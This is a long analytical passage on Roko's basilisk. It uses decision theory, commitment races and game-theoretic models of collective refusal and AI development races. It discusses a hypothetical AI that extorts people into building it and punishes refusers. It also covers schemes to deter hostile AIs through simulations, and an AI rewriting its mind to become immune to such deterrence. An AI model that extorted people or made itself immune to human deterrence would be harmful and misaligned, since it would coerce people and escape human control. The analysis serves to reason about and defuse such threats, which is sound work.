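A policy of refusing lowers f, the chance that the AI follows through on its threat. Suppose f is 0.1 for someone whom the threat might move, and that 0.09 of this comes from AIs that punish people only if the prospect of punishment could have persuaded them to help. Those AIs have no reason to punish someone they would have expected to refuse anyway. For a firm refuser, f is therefore only 0.01, and even if the AI is certain to exist, her expected loss from punishment is 10, half of what she would lose by helping. A causal reasoner who treats f as fixed at 0.1 would help, believing that this made her 80 better off.

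If 0.09 came instead from AIs that punish regardless, the refuser would face an expected loss of 90, and helping would be the better policy. An AI whose builders programmed it to punish, or one with a taste for retribution, would punish a target whether or not the target could have been persuaded. An AI concerned with its reputation might do the same. A policy of refusal clearly deals with only one possible source of f, the AI that follows a logical decision theory. The acausal threat depends on that source, but the others need separate answers.

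The AI must also be able to recognise a firm refuser. If it punished everyone who had not helped, it would treat her the same as someone who had meant to help but never did. Her refusal could then protect her only if enough other people refused as well.

### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines a man who will be ruined if his indiscretion becomes public, and who can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but not infallible predictor, and the man knows that he will never be in such a situation again, so refusing would not deter anybody. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. Functional decision theory advises against paying because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz questions the relevance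 of this, since "[n]ot being blackmailed isn't on the table" for a man who is already being blackmailed.

A commenter replied that under the theory the man should pay if the demand is small enough and the blackmailer fallible enough. If ruin is a loss of $1,000,000, someone following the theory refuses to pay $1 only when a refuser's chance of receiving the threat is below one in a million. Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but pointed out that if the blackmailer is reliable enough, under the theory the man should still accept ruin to save $1.

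Schwarz is right about that, and the advice does sound mad. The two sides disagree about what makes a choice good. Schwarz judges a choice by how well it turns out for someone already in the situation, however they got there. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider which situations a way of choosing tends to bring about. By their standard, the ruined man chose well but was very unlucky. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

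Even on the broader standard, refusers don't always do better. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that functional decision theory seems to match or beat its rivals in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in that problem and not on which theory she follows. They have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz later described a case called Newcomb's Revenge, in which one-boxers do worse because a demon fills the opaque box only for people who would have taken both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call this unfair, and says we can't know which disposition does better without knowing which problems we are likely to meet.

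In another of Schwarz's cases, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure they would make him miserable, and he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably not exist. He would rather exist miserably than not at all, so according to Schwarz the theory tells him to have children. A causal reasoner in his place remains childless and content. The same commenter objected that the father's choice must have been different, because the father's own existence did not depend on it in the same way. Schwarz replied that the son needs only some reason to believe the choices were the same. The son in effect accepts misery to secure an existence he already has, which is the kind of insurance Armstrong said always arrives too late.

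To evaluate refusing, a functional reasoner also has to suppose that a mathematical function gives a certain output, and for all but one of her options that supposition is false. Schwarz notes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a false supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they can't yet say in general how to work out what depends on a decision procedure's output, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. In the mechanical blackmail case, they stipulate that the blackmailer's prediction depends on that output. Nobody can stipulate this for an AI that doesn't exist, and if the AI's conduct doesn't depend on how people like her decide, the theory gives the same advice as causal decision theory.

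Schwarz also thinks that people can get most of the benefits of refusing without a new decision theory. If a man is so proud that submitting to blackmail is worse for him than exposure, he follows causal decision theory by refusing. Blackmailers who know this leave him alone. Pride also works against the threatening AI. Suppose the AI is certain to exist, f is 0.1 and L is 1000, so that the threat's leverage is 100. If helping means losing 20 in money and effort and 90 in self-respect, the total loss of 110 exceeds the leverage, so a causal reasoner refuses.

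*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. On this view, functional decision theory is about which commitments to make, and its defenders should call it "commitment theory" instead of presenting it as a rival to causal and evidential decision theory. This would remove much of the conflict, because one can think both that the man should pay his $1 now and that he would have been wise, years ago, to become someone who would refuse.

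Schwarz's objection is much weaker against refusing a threatening AI than against refusing a blackmailer. The blackmail victim in his example knows he is being threatened, whereas a person thinking about the AI has received no demand and doesn't know whether anyone will ever make one. The lower right-hand cell of the table is a remote possibility for her. If Schwarz is right about rational choice, she should go back to the causal calculation, which also favors not helping for any realistic p and f.

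### Who commits first

If people can adopt a policy of refusing no matter what the AI does, the AI can presumably adopt a policy of punishing refusal no matter what people do. If both do this, the person who refuses loses 1000 and the AI loses 1, and each would have done better if the other had given way.

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* argues that an agent who cares only about consequences gives in to credible threats, and makes threats whenever she expects others to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before the others do, like a driver in a game of chicken who speeds up until he cannot stop. If both drivers do this, they crash. Agents in a hurry also commit before they have thought enough. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to resist bullying and punish it heavily, but use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. Years later they meet, each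 regards the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war.

An agent commits "first" here if she settles her policy before learning about the other's, even if the other's was settled at an earlier date. This seems to favour people, since nobody can inspect the commitments of an AI that does not exist, while the AI could find out what people did. But an updateless AI might choose its policy as if it had not yet learned how people behave. With the figures used above, it would then consider punishing refusal worthwhile if it thought that more than one person in eleven would give in.

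In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed that people threaten the hostile AI instead. They would promise now that if humanity ever builds a friendly AI, it will run many simulations of the hostile AIs that somebody might have built, and will thwart any that turn on the simulated humans. As with Matolcsi's offer of planets, a real hostile AI might then spare people in case it was in a simulation. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that the philosopher Adam Elga had discussed a similar scheme in 2004, aimed at a human villain called Dr. Evil. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson thought his own scheme had only a small chance of working, but was worth trying given the stakes. It could fail if, for example, the AI's builders had programmed it to believe that its world was real, or had given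 it the goal of never letting anyone manipulate it.

Critics replied that the AI, before looking at the outside world, could alter its own mind so that it was unable to understand such threats. The people simulating it would then have no reason to carry out their threat, because it could not influence the AI. They could respond by promising to carry out the threat against every hostile AI, including any that had made itself unable to understand it. An AI that foresaw this promise would have a reason not to alter itself, unless it had already done so without considering what people might promise.

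Suppose a hostile AI wants to finish a long calculation. With invented numbers, it has a 0.9 chance of finishing if it uses everything on Earth and a 0.6 chance if it spares people, but in a simulation it fails unless it spares them. If it thinks its world has probability n of being real, ignoring the threat gives it a 0.9n chance of success and heeding the threat gives it 0.6, so it does better to ignore the threat when n is above two thirds. But n depends on how many simulations people would run, which depends on whether they expect the AI to heed the threat.

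The threatening AI and the people it threatens can each answer the other's commitment with one they claim to have made earlier, and neither side clearly moves first. An agent following logical decision theory chooses the best policy given how the other side's policy depends on her own, but the theory does not specify which side's policy depends on the other's.

Researchers are still working on how to keep agents from making incompatible commitments. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a "potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, still lists incompatible commitments as one way powerful AIs might come into conflict. The claim that a sufficiently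 clever agent never gives in to threats is therefore a prediction about how the problem will be solved.

However, the uncertainty also counts against the threat. The AI's policy can pressure a person only if she has reason to think it came first, and an unresolved regress gives her no such reason.

### Telling a threat from a hard bargain

A policy of refusing threats and accepting fair bargains needs a way to tell them apart, and nobody has a formal one. *Ultimatum Game* gives the example of a car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. If the buyer refuses to pay more than $5,300, he is offering the seller a tenth of the $3,000 gain. Some people would call "$5,300 or nothing" a threat and others would call it bargaining. According to the page, no one has derived the idea of a fair share from more basic principles of decision theory. *Ultimatum Game* also excludes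 nature from the policy. A farmer should not turn down a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since the field is not trying to influence her.

Hard cases like these matter less when considering the AI's threat. The seller is better off with $5,300 than if she had never met the buyer, so she has some reason to deal with him. A person facing the AI would be better off having nothing to do with it, whether she gives in or is punished for refusing. This is also true of ordinary extortion, but not of ordinary trade.

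A defender could reply that Roko's AI is more like a tax collector, because if everyone owes something towards saving 150,000 lives a day, punishing people who give nothing enforces a fair contribution. But unlike taxpayers, people threatened by Roko's AI can't find out what they owe or what happens if they don't give it, and they can't appeal. Someone who believes she has a duty to help save those lives can also act on it without any threat, by backing the kind of project RowanE described.

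### Whether people can bind themselves

Yudkowsky and Soares say that someone who follows functional decision theory needs no special mechanism to keep her resolutions. She goes to the gym this week because she sees that she will face the same decision next week, and that if she skips now she will skip then too. Most people find such resolutions harder to keep than this suggests. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had been unable to commit himself to anything.

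If people can't bind themselves to refuse, an AI predicting them would expect some to give in, so merely intending to refuse would not deter it. This is a serious problem in mechanical blackmail, where the victim has 24 hours to pay $1,000 or face ruin. Refusing the threatening AI is much easier, because there is no letter and no deadline, and a person refuses by going on with her life. She can do this even if the idea frightens her or she doubts that she could hold out against a real blackmailer, because the AI gains only if she helps build it.

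## The case that the threat is a reason not to build

Roko concluded that nobody should build such an AI, the opposite of the conclusion that made his thought experiment famous. A commenter called Gerard objected that threats would raise no money for the Singularity Institute, the research group behind LessWrong, and would bring a mob with pitchforks to its gates. According to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He proposed giving the AI a different goal that could not lead it to use "negative incentives" on people who were trying to reduce risks to human survival.

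Redesigning the AI so that it punishes nobody is easier to defend than building nothing. Suppose the AI would be worth 500 to each person, and someone who had not helped would face an expected loss of 100 from punishment once it existed. She would still be 400 better off with the AI than without it, so the threat alone doesn't show that people should build nothing. But an otherwise identical AI that punished nobody would be worth the full 500 to her. The redesign is still an improvement if the AI would be very unlikely to carry out its threat, but it is worth less effort. If the expected loss from punishment were only 1, she should give up no more than 1 for the redesign.

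Yudkowsky agreed that a design that turned out to be dangerous in this way should not be built. RationalWiki quotes him as writing, "I would just build a different AI instead". But he disagreed with Roko about whether the existing proposal was such a design, because he thought threatening people was contrary to the human values the AI would be pursuing.

Roko did suggest a way for worried donors to comply. In RationalWiki's account, a donor would resolve to give any lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. Roko accepted an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, so some version of the donor would win and donate the money. When somebody asked whether he was doing this himself, he answered "sure". Bensinger is right that Roko's argument was not an appeal for donations, but Roko seems to have thought that the threat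 gave an individual some reason to comply. That is consistent with thinking that people as a group should never create the AI that makes the threat.

### How later accounts reversed the argument

According to LessWrong's history of the episode, RationalWiki's editors thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he was criticising them. Because of the ban, RationalWiki's account remained the main source of information for several years.

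In Bensinger's tentative reconstruction, RationalWiki then described the basilisk as an argument that people used to win converts and donations, but gave no example of anyone using it that way. Other websites repeated the claim. Outer Places claimed that Roko said everyone should work to appease the AI, and Business Insider told its readers that they had better help the robots. Bensinger thought the mistake was serious because it made a bad argument that somebody once posted on a blog look like an attempt to extort money.

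A later version of RationalWiki's article reports Roko's wish to change the AI's design, but its summary describes the AI as "hypothetical, but inevitable". If the AI is inevitable, people can't prevent it by refusing to build it, and can only decide whether to help. Roko's conclusion makes sense only if people can still prevent the AI from existing.

### Ten people and one project

The causal case for helping treats p as fixed, which is reasonable for one person among millions. But p depends on what everyone else decides, and a group that decides together can change it.

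Suppose that only ten people could build a threatening AI, and that they will succeed if at least four of them help. Helping means a loss of 20. If the AI exists, anyone who refused faces an expected loss of 100, which is fL with the usual figures, and helpers are safe. Nobody cares about the AI for any other reason, so V is 0. One person's result depends on how many of the other nine help:

| Others who help | If she helps | If she refuses |
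|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | −20 (no AI) | 0 (no AI) |
| 3 | −20 (AI exists) | 0 (no AI) |
| 4 to 9 | −20 (AI exists) | −100 (AI exists) |

She should help only if at least four others do. So only two outcomes are stable. If nobody helps, anyone who starts loses 20 and gains nothing. If everybody helps, anyone who stops loses 100 instead of 20. With three helpers, for example, each would do better to stop, and with five, everyone else would do better to join.

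All ten people prefer that nobody helps, since each then loses nothing instead of 20. The group loses the most when exactly four people help. The helpers then lose a total of 80, and the other six lose a total of 600. Any one of the four could prevent this by stopping, which would also save her 20.

What she should do depends on what she expects from the others. With these figures the causal calculation favours helping when p is above 0.2, so she should help if there is more than a 20% chance that enough of the others will help without her. Suppose she thinks each of the other nine has the same independent chance of helping. The more helpers the project needs, the higher that chance has to be:

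| Helpers the project needs | Chance of each other person helping at which she breaks even |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 7 | 58% |
| 9 | 84% |
| 10 | none |

If the project needs all ten people, any one of them can stop it by refusing. Each is therefore in the pivotal engineer's position, and the threat gives her no reason to help, even if she expects the other nine to help.

The other end of the table is less reassuring for anyone who relies on collective refusal, because a real project might need only a small fraction of the people who could join it. If any four people out of a million could build the AI, someone outside the project would have a reason to help as soon as she thought each of the others had about a 2.3 in a million chance of helping. A few enthusiasts could build it even if almost everyone else refused. To prevent this, a large population needs the few people with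 the necessary skills to have no wish to build such an AI, or it needs laws that stop them.

### Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma

The ten-person game is a coordination game. Everyone would be better off if nobody helped, and a person who expects the others to refuse does better by refusing too. Horosphere called the situation of the people who face the threat a prisoner's dilemma, but that would also require helping to be each person's best choice whatever the others do. The ten people can solve their problem by agreeing to refuse, because nobody has a reason to break the agreement once they trust the others to keep it.

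The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma only if helping benefits a person even when nobody else helps. A reader commenting on LessWrong's history points out that the basilisk cannot exist unless people cooperate to create it, but adds that an AI would bring back the dilemma if it rewarded its builders as well as punishing everyone else.

Suppose, for example, that any one of ten people can build the AI alone, and that it gives its builders a prize of 100 to share equally. Each builder loses 20 by helping, and anyone who refuses loses 100 if the AI is built. A lone builder finishes 80 ahead. If others are already building, she loses at most 10 by joining and 100 by refusing. She should therefore help, whatever the others do. But if all ten help, each receives 10 and loses 20, so they would all have been better off if nobody had started.

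The prize creates a dilemma only if it is between 20 and 200. Below 20, a lone builder gains nothing and the game is still one of coordination. Above 200, all ten people gain by building. A prize also has less effect when the project needs four people, because nobody can gain by starting alone. But four people who conspire can share a prize of 100 and gain 5 each, while the other six lose 100 each. People who agree to refuse would therefore have to guard against groups as well as individuals.

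The restaurant owners threatened by the mayoral candidate were in a prisoner's dilemma even without a prize. She had a 40% chance of winning even if none of them donated, so donating protected an owner whatever the others did. A threatening AI would put people in the same position only if there were a substantial chance that somebody outside the group would build it.

### Agreeing to build the wrong AI

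The ten-person game assumes that any AI the group builds will be threatening. A LessWrong user argued in 2026 that this assumption hides a harder coordination problem. Before people can fear being left out of a project to build a punishing AI, they have to expect that the project will produce one. Builders would have to pass over many other designs and settle on an oddly menacing one that most of them have no reason to want.

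Being confident that some powerful AI is coming is not enough to make helping the better choice, just as it wasn't with the AI that only wants to arrive sooner. Even someone who is sure that the other nine will help does better to refuse, unless she thinks the group has more than a one in five chance of choosing a threatening design.

The person who raised the subject replied that the builders might not get to choose, since the AI might want to exist whatever they intended. The user answered that an AI could want to exist without being willing to extort people. That seems right, because an AI could welcome help without punishing anyone who withheld it.

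The same user contrasted threatening AIs with AIs that might kill everyone, including their builders. In the ten-person game, such an AI would replace the punishment with a loss of 100 for all ten people whenever it exists. If the project succeeds, a person who helped then loses 120 and one who refused loses 100. Each person should therefore refuse whatever the others do, even if certain that the project will succeed. The original threat gives people a reason to help only because it spares helpers. A harm that falls on everybody belongs in V, and a large negative V is a reason not to help.

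By this reasoning, people should find it easier to agree not to build an AI that would spare nobody than one that would reward or protect its builders. The user still thought such an agreement was almost impossible in practice, because too few people were convinced of the danger. Someone who doubts that the AI will be lethal may also expect to profit from building it, which can bring back the pressure to join in.

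### Racing without a threat

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) studies this kind of pressure. In recursive self-improvement, an AI designs a better AI, which in turn designs a better one. At an AI safety meeting Conitzer attended, people disagreed about whether the decision to start this process is a prisoner's dilemma. In Conitzer's model, two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start. A player who starts gains 1, and the process does expected damage r to both players.

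If both start and the damage adds up, each ends with 1 − 2r. Starting changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. When r is 1/4, both should start, and both end up better off. When r is 3/4, each still does better by starting, but both end with −1/2, when they would have had 0 if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When r is 3/2, starting is a mistake whatever the other player does.

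Conitzer also considers the possibility that two processes are no more dangerous than one, because either all such processes end in disaster or none do. With r at 3/2, a player's results are:

| | Other player starts | Other player does not start |
|---|---|---|
| Starts | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Does not start | −1.5 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt, a coordination game named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Both players do best if neither starts. But a player who expects the other to start expects to suffer the damage anyway, and might as well start too and get the benefit.

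Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these two extremes. If the second process adds half as much damage as the first, all four kinds of game are possible:

| Damage added by the second process | Both gain if both start | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Starting is always a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | r below 1 | never | r above 1 | never |
| Half of r | r below 2/3 | r from 2/3 to 1 | r from 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
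| All of r | r below 1/2 | r from 1/2 to 1 | never | r above 1 |

Conitzer's stag hunt resembles the threat game, although it involves no threats. Suppose two people face a threatening AI that either of them could build alone. Helping leaves a person 80 better off if the other helps and 20 worse off if the other does not, so she should help if she thinks the other is more than 1/5 likely to help. In the stag hunt, starting gains a player 1 if the other starts and loses 0.5 if the other does not, so the break-even chance is 1/3. In both games, each player's reason to act depends on what she expects the other to do. But a player who holds back in the threat game is punished if the other helps, whereas in the stag hunt she only misses a benefit.

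Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in the bad outcome, since not starting is the natural default. The paper explains this with the example of two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both are used to lighting tiny candles, which have never done any harm. One day only large candles are on sale, and each tenant lights one because each expects the other to. AI developers may similarly be so used to everyone pressing ahead that they expect everyone to keep doing so when the danger is much greater.

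*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game whose payoffs could produce this kind of habit. In a single round, two players get 2 each if both choose unsafe development and 1 each if both choose safe development, so neither unsafe player has any reason to regret the choice in that round. Over the whole race, though, unsafe players accumulate a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe expect totals of 59, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding that loss. The unsafe pair therefore does worse if the chance of losing everything is above about 13%, even though unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

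### When a race stops being a dilemma

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) supports the more pessimistic view of AI races. It argues that the only stable outcome is for every developer to speed up as much as possible, although all of them would be better off if they held back together. It adds that caution can make the race worse, because developers see falling behind as a certain and immediate loss, and disaster as only a possible future one. Those who most dislike risk therefore hurry to avoid the certain loss.

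This conclusion requires that a developer gain by racing even when its rivals hold back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues that a large enough chance of disaster removes that gain. The model has two sides, each of which can build a superintelligent AI or refrain. If both build, each is equally likely to win the race, and there is some chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which is equally bad for both sides. Suppose that winning is worth 10, losing to the other side's AI is worth −10, and disaster is worth −90:

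| Chance of disaster | Only this side builds | Both build | Only the other side builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +5 | −4.5 | −14 | 0 |
| 20% | −10 | −18 | −26 | 0 |

When the chance of disaster is 5%, each side does better by building, whether or not the other builds, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When the chance is 20%, a side that expects the other to refrain does better by refraining too, so the game is a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other when the chance of disaster equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the size of the loss in a disaster, which here is 10 ÷ (10 + 90), or 10%. If disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the change would come at 1%. How bad it is to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, because a side can lose the race only if the other side builds.

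The post concludes that two sides who take the danger seriously enough could agree to stop without punishing cheating, since neither would want to cheat. The hard part is assuring each side that the other has stopped. One reader replied that individual leaders might value winning much more than in the post's examples, because a superintelligent AI could save them from dying of old age. If winning were as good as disaster is bad, the chance of disaster would have to exceed 50% before the race became a stag hunt.

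Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which one country may be ahead of the other. Each country either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. When they fear it less, both race. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to pause, or the leader may pause while the country behind races to overtake it.

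The country that is behind corresponds to the lone builder with a prize, and its position shows why an agreement can fail even when the strongest party wants to keep it. All these results depend on numbers nobody has measured, especially how bad each government or company thinks a disaster would be, so the models can't show which game the real competitors are playing. They do show that a race doesn't prove the competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma, since people also race in a stag hunt when they expect others to.

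### What belief in inevitability does

In a coordination game, a widespread belief that the AI is inevitable can cause people to build it. If each of the ten people is sure that the other nine will help, all ten help, and the AI is built as they predicted. Their correct prediction does not show that the AI was inevitable, because if they had all been sure that nobody would help, nobody would have helped.

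A few people who are convinced that the AI is inevitable can give others a reason to help build it. Suppose three of the ten believe this and will help no matter what. If the other seven all refuse, the project fails and the three each lose 20 for nothing. But the project now needs only one more helper, so any of the seven would have a reason to join if she thought each of the other six had more than a 3.7% chance of joining, compared with 27% when nobody was committed. With a fourth believer, the AI is certain to exist and everyone else should help. People who want the group to refuse therefore have good reason to dispute claims of inevitability early, before there are enough believers to build the AI by themselves.

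The belief has the same effect in Conitzer's stag hunt. A player who is certain that the other will start gets −0.5 by starting and −1.5 by holding back, and so starts too. But when r is 3/2 and the damage adds up fully, starting gives that player −2 and holding back still gives −1.5. The other player's certain start is therefore a good reason to join only if joining brings more benefit than it adds harm.

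Roussel and colleagues find that certainty encourages racing in another way. If countries are sure what it takes to build a superintelligent AI, a small lead is enough to win, which makes the leader confident and the country behind it desperate. If they are moderately uncertain, neither can count on winning a race, and a pause is in their interest under a wider range of conditions.

Defector says the basilisk's "basic trick" is to treat the future as already settled. It accuses people in the AI industry of wanting everyone to accept their technology as inevitable so that the public stops asking whether to build it. The essay offers little evidence about their motives. Its main examples are two Anthropic employees who had warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, one of whom had just resigned. The criticism of the basilisk is fair to the popular version, which assumes the AI is coming anyway,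 but it does not apply to Roko's, because he thought people could still choose not to build the AI.

The most serious limit on the case for collective refusal is that people outside the group may build the AI anyway. Suppose outsiders have a 30% chance of building it whatever the ten people do. Each of the ten then faces an expected loss of 30 if they all refuse, but loses only 20 if they all help. An agreement to refuse would leave them worse off even if they trusted one another, and Roko's conclusion would be useful only to a larger group that included the outsiders.

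Whether the limit applies depends on evidence about what the outsiders are building. There is plenty of evidence that companies are racing to build more capable AI. Conitzer names several that are openly pursuing recursive self-improvement, and Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. A developer therefore has good grounds to expect its rivals to continue. But none of this is evidence that anyone is building an AI to punish people who did not help, and no company has announced such a project. A person who ignores the threat therefore has no reason to think that others are building that AI without her.

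## How the threat compares with the reason to build a benevolent AI

Most people who help an AI project have no threat in mind. They work for it or give it money because they expect the AI to do good, and the donors in Roko's post were people of this kind. For them, the gain from helping is

**dV − c**

Here V is what the good AI would be worth to the person, and d is how much her help raises its chance of existing. When her help barely changes a threatening AI's chance of existing, her gain from obeying the threat is pfL − c.

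The first expression doesn't contain p. If a benevolent AI will probably exist without her help, she will probably enjoy it anyway, so its being likely gives her no reason to help. But the threat's leverage depends on p and not on d. The table gives both reasons, before subtracting c, for a person who cares only about herself. It assumes that the benevolent AI is worth 1000 to her, that fL is 100 as usual, and that p and d are the same for both AIs.

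| Her position | p | d | Reason to help the benevolent AI, dV | Leverage of the threat, pfL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal engineer | 0 | 1 | 1000 | 0 |
| Important contributor | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 50 |
| One small donor among many | 0.5 | one in a billion | 0.000001 | 50 |
| Bystander to a certain success | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The benevolent project therefore appeals most to people whose help is essential, while the threat has the most force with people whose help hardly matters. Someone who comes to believe that a certain AI will be built whatever she does also has less reason to help build it if it is benevolent, but more reason if it is threatening.

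### One chance in a billion

The ordinary reason seems far too weak in the third row only because she cares about nobody else. Suppose the benevolent AI would be worth 1000 to each of 8 billion people. Someone who cares about each of them as much as she does about herself has a V of 8 trillion, so raising the AI's chance by one in a billion is worth 8000 to her. Subtracting the 20 she loses by helping leaves a net gain of 7980.

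She doesn't have to be a saint. The reason is already strong enough for a person who gives each stranger a small fraction of the weight she gives herself:

| Weight on each stranger | dV | Gain from helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | −20 |
| 1/1000 | 8 | −12 |
| 1/400 | 20 | 0 |
| 1/100 | 80 | +60 |
| 1 | 8000 | +7980 |

A purely selfish person would need a d of at least 0.02, a one-in-fifty chance of making the difference, to break even. Voting has the same structure. One vote almost never decides an election, so a selfish voter has little reason to vote, but for someone who cares about others, a small chance of giving millions of people a better government can be worth the effort.

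People have made this calculation about AI in earnest. According to RationalWiki, the Singularity Institute used to claim that donations saved eight lives per dollar. A dollar would save eight lives on average if it raised the chance of saving 8 billion people by one in a billion. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran the institute, said that critics had taken the claim out of context. Anna Salamon, who had worked there, wrote in 2014 that her estimate was still high but lower than in 2009, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

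Nobody has measured d, and an error in V can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the project has a 10% chance of producing a harmful AI by mistake, and that this would be a loss of 10,000 to each person. The project's expected value per person is then 0.9 × 1000 − 0.1 × 10,000, or −100. The impartial altruist's dV becomes −800, and helping leaves her 820 worse off. With these figures, she should help only if the chance of a harmful result is below about 9%. The difference would hardly matter to a selfish donor, but it gives the altruist a strong reason to find out what a project is likely to build before she supports it.

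Multiplying a tiny d by an enormous V also resembles Pascal's mugging. The resemblance is weaker when d is one person's share of a joint effort with a noticeable effect. If a million people each raise the AI's chance by one in a billion, together they raise it by a tenth of a percentage point, and somebody could at least look for evidence of that. The resemblance is stronger when the number of lives is increased to make up for missing evidence. RationalWiki reports that in the original discussion, one argument against dismissing a probability of one in a billion was that 10⁵⁰ lives were at stake. With that many lives, raising the chance of saving them by one in 10⁴⁵ would be worth 100,000 lives, but nobody can tell whether a donation would raise the chance by that much or lower it by that much. The altruistic reason is much sounder when it rests on the people now alive.

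Caring about others also weakens the threat. Suppose a billion people have heard of a threatening AI and refused to help, so that each faces an expected loss of 100 if it exists. A helper who raises the AI's chance of existing by one in a billion adds 100 to the expected harm to other people. Even if the AI is almost certain to exist, an impartial altruist who doesn't otherwise value it would avoid a loss of 100 by helping, but she would give up 20 to do so and add 100 to the harm to others, for a total of −20. A selfish person would ignore the harm to others and gain 80.

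Roko's AI was also supposed to do a great deal of good. If, leaving the punishment aside, it would be worth 1000 to everybody, the altruist has a reason worth 8000 to help it. The threat can add at most 100, so she would help anyway. The threat could only sway someone who cared little about other people and was confident that this AI would exist.

### Leaving the work to others

A billion selfish people could all gain from a benevolent AI and still fail to build it. Suppose each gave 20, and the effects of their contributions added up to raise the chance of the AI being built from 0 to 1. Their contributions would total 20 billion, and the 8 billion people alive would gain 8 trillion, or 1000 each. Each contributor would finish 980 ahead, but someone who gave nothing would finish 1000 ahead. Any contributor could therefore do better by giving nothing, because withholding one contribution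 would barely reduce the chance of the AI being built.

This is the free rider problem. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that together tend to produce it, and the selfish donor meets all of them: what each person receives depends mainly on how much the others contribute, her own contribution probably costs her more than it brings her, and her choice has little effect on the others' choices.

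David Hume described the problem in his *Treatise* of 1739–40. Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. With a thousand neighbours the agreement fails, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. In this report's terms, each of the two neighbours is pivotal, while each of the thousand has a d close to zero. The economist Mancur Olson developed the point in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), arguing that in a democracy small, tightly organised groups tend to get their way at the expense of larger, looser ones.

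Group size also matters for AI, since a project that only fifty people in the world can carry out may face no free rider problem. A selfish researcher who raises its chance of success by 0.03 gains an expected 30 from her own share of the benefit and loses 20 by helping, so she helps. Cullity makes the same point about policing. A person may prefer not to pay for a police force that millions of others support, yet find it worthwhile to join a local patrol where no police exist.

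The problem is worse if the AI will arrive after today's contributors have died. Cullity, discussing climate change, notes that when one generation passes its burdens to the next, its members may not benefit even if they all hold back. A good AI a century away would be worth nothing to a selfish person now. If everyone alive gave 20, each would lose 20. They would have no shared interest in organising to build it, and only concern for later people could justify the expense.

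One remedy is to give people a private incentive to contribute. Olson's example is a trade union that offers its members cheaper insurance. A worker gets the higher wages the union wins whether or not he joins, but he gets the discount only if he joins. *Free Riders*, an encyclopedia article, points out that such incentives can either reward cooperation or punish its absence. Thomas Hobbes relied on punishment, arguing in *Leviathan* (1651) that people need a ruler strong enough to make breaking the peace against their interests. Cullity adds that penalties replace one free rider problem with a milder one, because the group must spend resources on monitoring and punishment that would be unnecessary if people cooperated willingly.

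Roko's AI is an attempt at Hobbes's remedy by a ruler who does not exist yet. A future AI could also try Olson's.

### What a reward adds

Suppose an AI would give its helpers a private reward W, on top of whatever good it does for everyone, and that the chance of its keeping this promise is f. A person who helps can receive the reward whenever the AI exists, which has probability p + d. The gain from helping becomes

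**dV + (p + d)fW − c**

The threat contributes pfL, so a reward and a punishment of equal size differ by dfW. With f at 0.1 and both W and L at 1000:

| p | d | Threat, pfL | Reward, (p + d)fW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | close to 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The first row covers the pivotal engineer. No threat of punishment can motivate her to help, but a reward can, because her help brings about the AI that will reward her. If she thinks the AI's existence would be a loss of 500 to her, the reward's expected value must exceed 520 to make up for both that loss and the 20 she loses by helping. With f at 0.1, W would have to exceed 5200.

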